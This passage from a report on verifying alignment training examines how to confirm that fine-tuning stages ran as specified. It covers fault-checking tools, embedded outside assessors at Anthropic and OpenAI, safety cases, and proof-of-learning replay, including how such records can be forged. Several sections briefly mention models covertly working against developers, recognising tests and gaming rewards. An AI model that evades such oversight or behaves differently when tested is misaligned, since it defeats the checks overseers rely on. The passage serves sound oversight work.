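A run can pass every check if its specification is wrong. If the preference labels were swapped, two independent programs would both learn to recommend spyware, so their results would agree closely. If a dataset were missing from the configuration, as with Claude Opus 4, both programs would omit it. TrainCheck would find normal optimizer steps, and Plumbline would find the right tokens in every row that did arrive. A flawed reward would also pass these checks, but Bajaj would detect it with a separate test of human preferences.

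Some of the methods could still be adapted. TrainCheck's equality template could express the rule that a DPO reference model never changes, if the trusted runs include DPO. Planting faults also works for labels. A developer can swap 5% of the preference pairs in a copy of the data and ask a colleague to review 50 of them. The sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one swapped pair, so a reviewer who reports none has probably missed something. This tests the review process, but it can't show that the labelling policy is right.

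The table compares what the approaches need and what they tend to miss:

| Approach | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Sound runs of similar code | Saved files, compiled code, faults already in the sound runs |
| torchtest2 | A model and one batch | Faults in the data, the training loop or distributed training |
| Plumbline | A trusted reference for each part, and a human reviewer | New layers with no reference, small gradient errors |
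| Two implementations | A second complete set of training software | Mistakes that both share |

For a small team, torchtest2 is the easiest place to start. It is free, and a typical check of a small model takes about a second, so the team can run it whenever someone changes the model, adapter or optimizer code. The team should also add the two least demanding comparisons from Tran and Dang's study, which are the untrained model's loss and the tokens of a few records. Verma's one-line assertion that the mask isn't empty takes almost no effort to add. TrainCheck becomes worthwhile once the team has a few sound runs of its own code, as long as that code doesn't depend on the compiler.

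A lab that trains many models has more reason to build a tool like Plumbline and to repeat the scan whenever it adopts a new model or framework version. Wen and colleagues plan to release Plumbline as open source. If a new architecture has no public implementation, the lab would have to write its own reference implementation, ideally using people who didn't write the training code. The lab could then use TrainCheck to monitor long runs for faults that appear only later.

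Most labs can compare two existing frameworks, as Limozin and colleagues did with OpenRLHF and verl, instead of writing a second training stack. The frameworks should share as few libraries as possible. Comparing OpenRLHF with TRL would not have exposed the offloading fault if both had used DeepSpeed with the affected settings.

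## What a lab or an outside assessor can verify

A developer who reports that alignment training worked could mean that the stage ran as specified, that it changed the model, or that it gave the model the intended disposition. The third claim is the hardest to support, because a disposition is a tendency that also holds in situations nobody has tested.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Claude Opus 4 was trained without one of its datasets, even though the training software followed its configuration file exactly. Random rewards raised a Qwen model's score, although they carried no information about which replies were good. A training stage can also run correctly and change the model, yet leave it unable to refuse once a reply has opened with harmful text.

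### Who can check what

| Claim | The lab | An assessor with inside access | Someone with public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage ran as specified | Compare the plan with row counts, token hashes and logs | Inspect the same records, if the agreement covers them | Rerun the recipe, if the developer has published it |
| It changed the model | Compare the checkpoints from just before and just after, and run controls | Test both checkpoints, if the lab provides both | Compare published checkpoints, if there are any |
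| It produced the intended disposition | Test many conditions and monitor real use | Test internal checkpoints without the safety filters, and read raw reasoning | Test the released model, filters included |

The lab can check more than an outside assessor can, but only if it keeps the records. If it deletes the checkpoint saved before a training stage, it has to repeat the earlier training to find out what that stage changed.

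The public can check very little about a model whose weights are secret. Repeated requests may reveal that the model has changed, but not which training stage changed it. Even professional evaluators learn little this way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release through the same kind of interface that customers use, plus a small amount of information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. METR was testing capability, where one success proves that the ability exists. Disposition is harder to test because a good reply doesn't prove that the next one will be good.

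An outside assessor can check more when the training recipe is open. Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Tülu 3, so an assessor can count the safety examples in the training data, compare the model before and after each stage, and repeat a stage with different software.

### What developers publish about their training

Companies release the leading closed models with system cards, which mostly report tests of the model. The Claude Opus 4 card is unusually informative about a training failure because it discloses the missing dataset. But its comparison of early snapshots with the released model can't separate the effect of adding that dataset from the effects of the other remedies.

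Outside evaluators sometimes compare checkpoints too in their contributions to system cards. According to Apollo Research's publication list, *Scheming research*, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints in July 2026. Comparing checkpoints gives better evidence of change during training than testing the final model alone, but it can't isolate the effect of one stage if several stages lie between them.

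To isolate a stage's effect, the developer has to train a second model without that stage. The Tülu 3 paper reports a similar test of data within a stage, which repeated supervised fine-tuning without the safety examples. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic came close to isolating a stage when they compared Claude models trained on different versions of the alignment data, but they published this as separate research, not in a system card. A system card's failure to mention such a run is no evidence that the developer never did one, because labs run many experiments that they don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to share.

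Nobody outside the leading labs can estimate how often their alignment stages fail silently. The public knows about the missing Opus 4 dataset and the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment because the companies chose to describe them, and a company that discloses more faults may just be more open.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers used to depend on what a company sent them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 risk report, it received an unredacted copy, a draft internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

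In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He said they should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models; *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to six METR staff. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

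Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and put in the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They were studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so their report isn't evidence about whether any alignment stage worked.

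An outside assessor may not be able to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Suppose an assessor found that only twelve of 5,000 safety rows had reached the trainer. Under similar terms, the public might learn that a safety dataset was largely missing, but not its name, its size or the cause. Other labs could then not check whether their own software had the same fault.

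METR can also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. These objections matter less for a row count, which can be checked directly against the plan, than for a judgement the company would dislike. But a company that can withdraw access can also decide which counts the assessor sees.

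### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. All four organizations will see something from training, but not the same things:

| Assessor | Main task | Training evidence that the terms mention |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
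| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's replies during training, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The model's internal activity |

Apollo's access comes closest to what an assessor would need to check whether a stage ran as specified. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers, but answering it might not reveal a silent no-op. A safety dataset that never reached the trainer would not reward any behavior, so Apollo could correctly find no such incentive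 in a run whose safety stage had failed.

METR's first assessment covers a single reinforcement learning run. It would not cover a fault in earlier supervised fine-tuning or preference training unless the fault affected the model's behaviour during that run. Goodfire's task, debugging training runs, comes closest to finding silent faults, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That needn't make the debugging worse, but outsiders will learn only what Goodfire publishes.

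Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions an outside assessor works under. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or decline. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

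Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters for training faults because an informal remark can reveal one, as when a colleague's remark on Slack led Anthropic to its missing dataset. If an OpenAI engineer made a similar remark to Apollo, Apollo would have to find the configuration file or the row counts to publish it without OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could at least report that it had declined.

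Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

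There is no agreed standard for what an assessor should see, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that assessments include companies' training practices and that evaluators keep full editorial control. For alignment fine-tuning, a useful minimum would be the checkpoints from before and after each stage, the manifest written before the run, and the counts the trainer recorded. An assessor could compare these in a few days without seeing confidential details of pretraining.

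### Safety cases

A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

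OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release. OpenAI relies mainly on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and on protection against misuse after release.

Containment and monitoring would limit the damage from a model whose alignment training had failed, whatever the cause, because they don't depend on that training having worked. But the developer can't use them to determine whether it did.

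A safety case could state that claim explicitly. In the surveillance example, the claim might be that the safety data makes the model decline requests to spy on a partner. The evidence would be that all 5,000 safety rows reached the trainer with their replies unmasked, that the server gives a set of test replies the same probabilities as the trained model does, and that refusals rose to 75% with the safety rows but only to 62% without them. An assessor could try to disprove each of these statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this kind of assessment, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims.

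In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that such verification is premature for the largest risks, since companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. This is a strong objection to certifying a model's disposition, but it applies much less to checking a row count or comparing two checkpoints, where the methods are already good enough.

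### Replaying a training run

An assessor who inspects training records also has to know that they are genuine. One way is to repeat part of the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name "proof of learning", originally to settle disputes about who had trained a model. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint with the optimizer's state, and records the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds.
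2. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each item at the time, so that nobody can change the record later without detection.
3. After the run, the verifier picks some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training steps on the recorded data.
4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the next saved checkpoint.

Suppose a run of 10,000 steps has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes 100 segments. If $f$ of the $N$ segments are false and the verifier replays $k$ at random, the chance of missing every false one is

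$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-f}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Replaying ten of 100 segments, chosen at random, takes about a tenth of the original computation. The chance of missing every false segment is 2.3% if 30 are false and 90% if only one is. An alignment stage is usually short compared with pretraining, so the verifier may be able to replay all of it. Otherwise, the verifier should at least choose segments that contain the safety data.

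The checkpoints also need storage space. With AdamW, each checkpoint of a model with seven billion weights takes up about 84 GB for the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's two running averages, so the 101 checkpoints in this example would take up about 8.5 TB. The same number of checkpoints for an adapter with ten million trainable parameters, such as Tran and Dang's, would take up about 12 GB.

### How rounding limits the check

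An honest replay of a training run rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.0004 to 1.000 twice gives 1.000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and the total then rounds to 1.001. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over many training steps.

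Even a tiny difference in the replayed weights changes their hash completely, so the verifier can't just compare hashes. It has to accept any result within some distance of the saved checkpoint, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Jia and colleagues had the verifier focus on the largest weight changes. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, showed how to forge records that would pass such checks.

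The allowance is a particular problem for alignment training, which often changes the weights very little. A verifier can measure the normal discrepancy by replaying one segment twice on different hardware, then replay the segment without the safety rows as a positive control. If that result still falls within the allowance, the comparison of weights is too coarse to confirm that the safety rows had any effect. The hash of the data is still exact, so it would reveal whether someone had removed a row from the record.

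In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh described a way to remove the discrepancy. The trainer computes with more digits than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded in borderline cases. A verifier with a different processor follows the same rounding decisions and gets identical weights. They demonstrated this on GPT-2 and an image model, both tiny by current standards. An assessor inside a lab can more simply replay the segment on the lab's own machines with settings that fix the order of the additions.

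A verifier can also use a statistical test that takes less compute than repeating the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud pointed out in 2023 that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can look for this effect in the saved checkpoints. For instance, the loss on 100 safety rows might fall from 1.15 to 0.70 over the segment that contains them, and from 1.15 to 0.95 on 100 similar rows the model never saw. The extra drop of 0.25 is evidence that the model trained on the safety rows. If a faulty mask had hidden their replies, the two groups would have improved by about the same amount. An honest developer can therefore use the test to look for a silent no-op, although at a low learning rate the difference may be too small to measure.

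Cryptographic proofs would let a verifier check the computation without seeing the data or the weights. That would help protect trade secrets, but producing the proofs is very slow. A system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with ten million weights and batches of 16 images. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months, even though the model is hundreds of times smaller than a seven-billion-weight language model.

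### Proof that a faulty recipe was followed

All these methods test whether a run matches its record, so most silent no-ops would pass. Like the automated checkers, they would miss a dataset left out of the configuration or a set of swapped labels, because the replay repeats the mistake. With the DeepSpeed offloading fault, a replay using the same version of DeepSpeed would discard the same gradients, and the developer would have a valid certificate for a run that had lost seven-eighths of its data.

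Proof-of-training methods were built to catch developers who lie about a run, but the documented silent no-ops were honest mistakes. To catch mistakes, the verifier needs a reference that didn't come from the run. The verifier can compare the recorded data with a manifest written beforehand, or replay a segment in an independent framework. Replaying in a different framework requires a larger tolerance for rounding differences, but comparing gradient norms should still have exposed the DeepSpeed fault.

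### Whether behavioural tests are enough

There is a good case for ignoring all these records and testing only behaviour. Users are affected by what the model does, whichever training stage taught it, and a developer with perfect records could still have a badly behaved model. A behavioural test can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for, including a mistake in the recipe itself. Anthropic found its missing dataset because of how its model behaved, and Hugging Face found its blank system prompts only when SmolLM3 failed to act like a pirate.

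Tests cover few situations. If a model gives no harmful reply to 10,000 test prompts, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, or 300 per million requests. This limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Even a very large test with ordinary prompts could have missed how the early Opus 4 snapshots behaved under a custom system prompt. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before anyone tests the final checkpoint. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

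Defenders of behavioural testing can answer that training records don't cover untested situations either. An assessor who knows that 5,000 safety rows reached the trainer still can't tell how the model will respond to a request unlike any of them. Kutasov and colleagues trained on examples very close to the test scenarios and saw only a modest improvement, although nothing was wrong in the pipeline. On this view, assessors should deal with narrow tests by broadening them.

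No test set covers everything, and training records help developers and assessors decide what to test by showing where the gaps are likely to be. If the trainer consumed no rows with harmful system prompts, an assessor knows to test harmful system prompts first. Records also matter when a developer expects the model to behave well in new situations because it was trained to. That expectation depends on the training having taken place, which a refusal rate can't confirm, since the model may have learned to refuse in an earlier stage. If the developer claims only that the model passed certain tests, the tests are enough.
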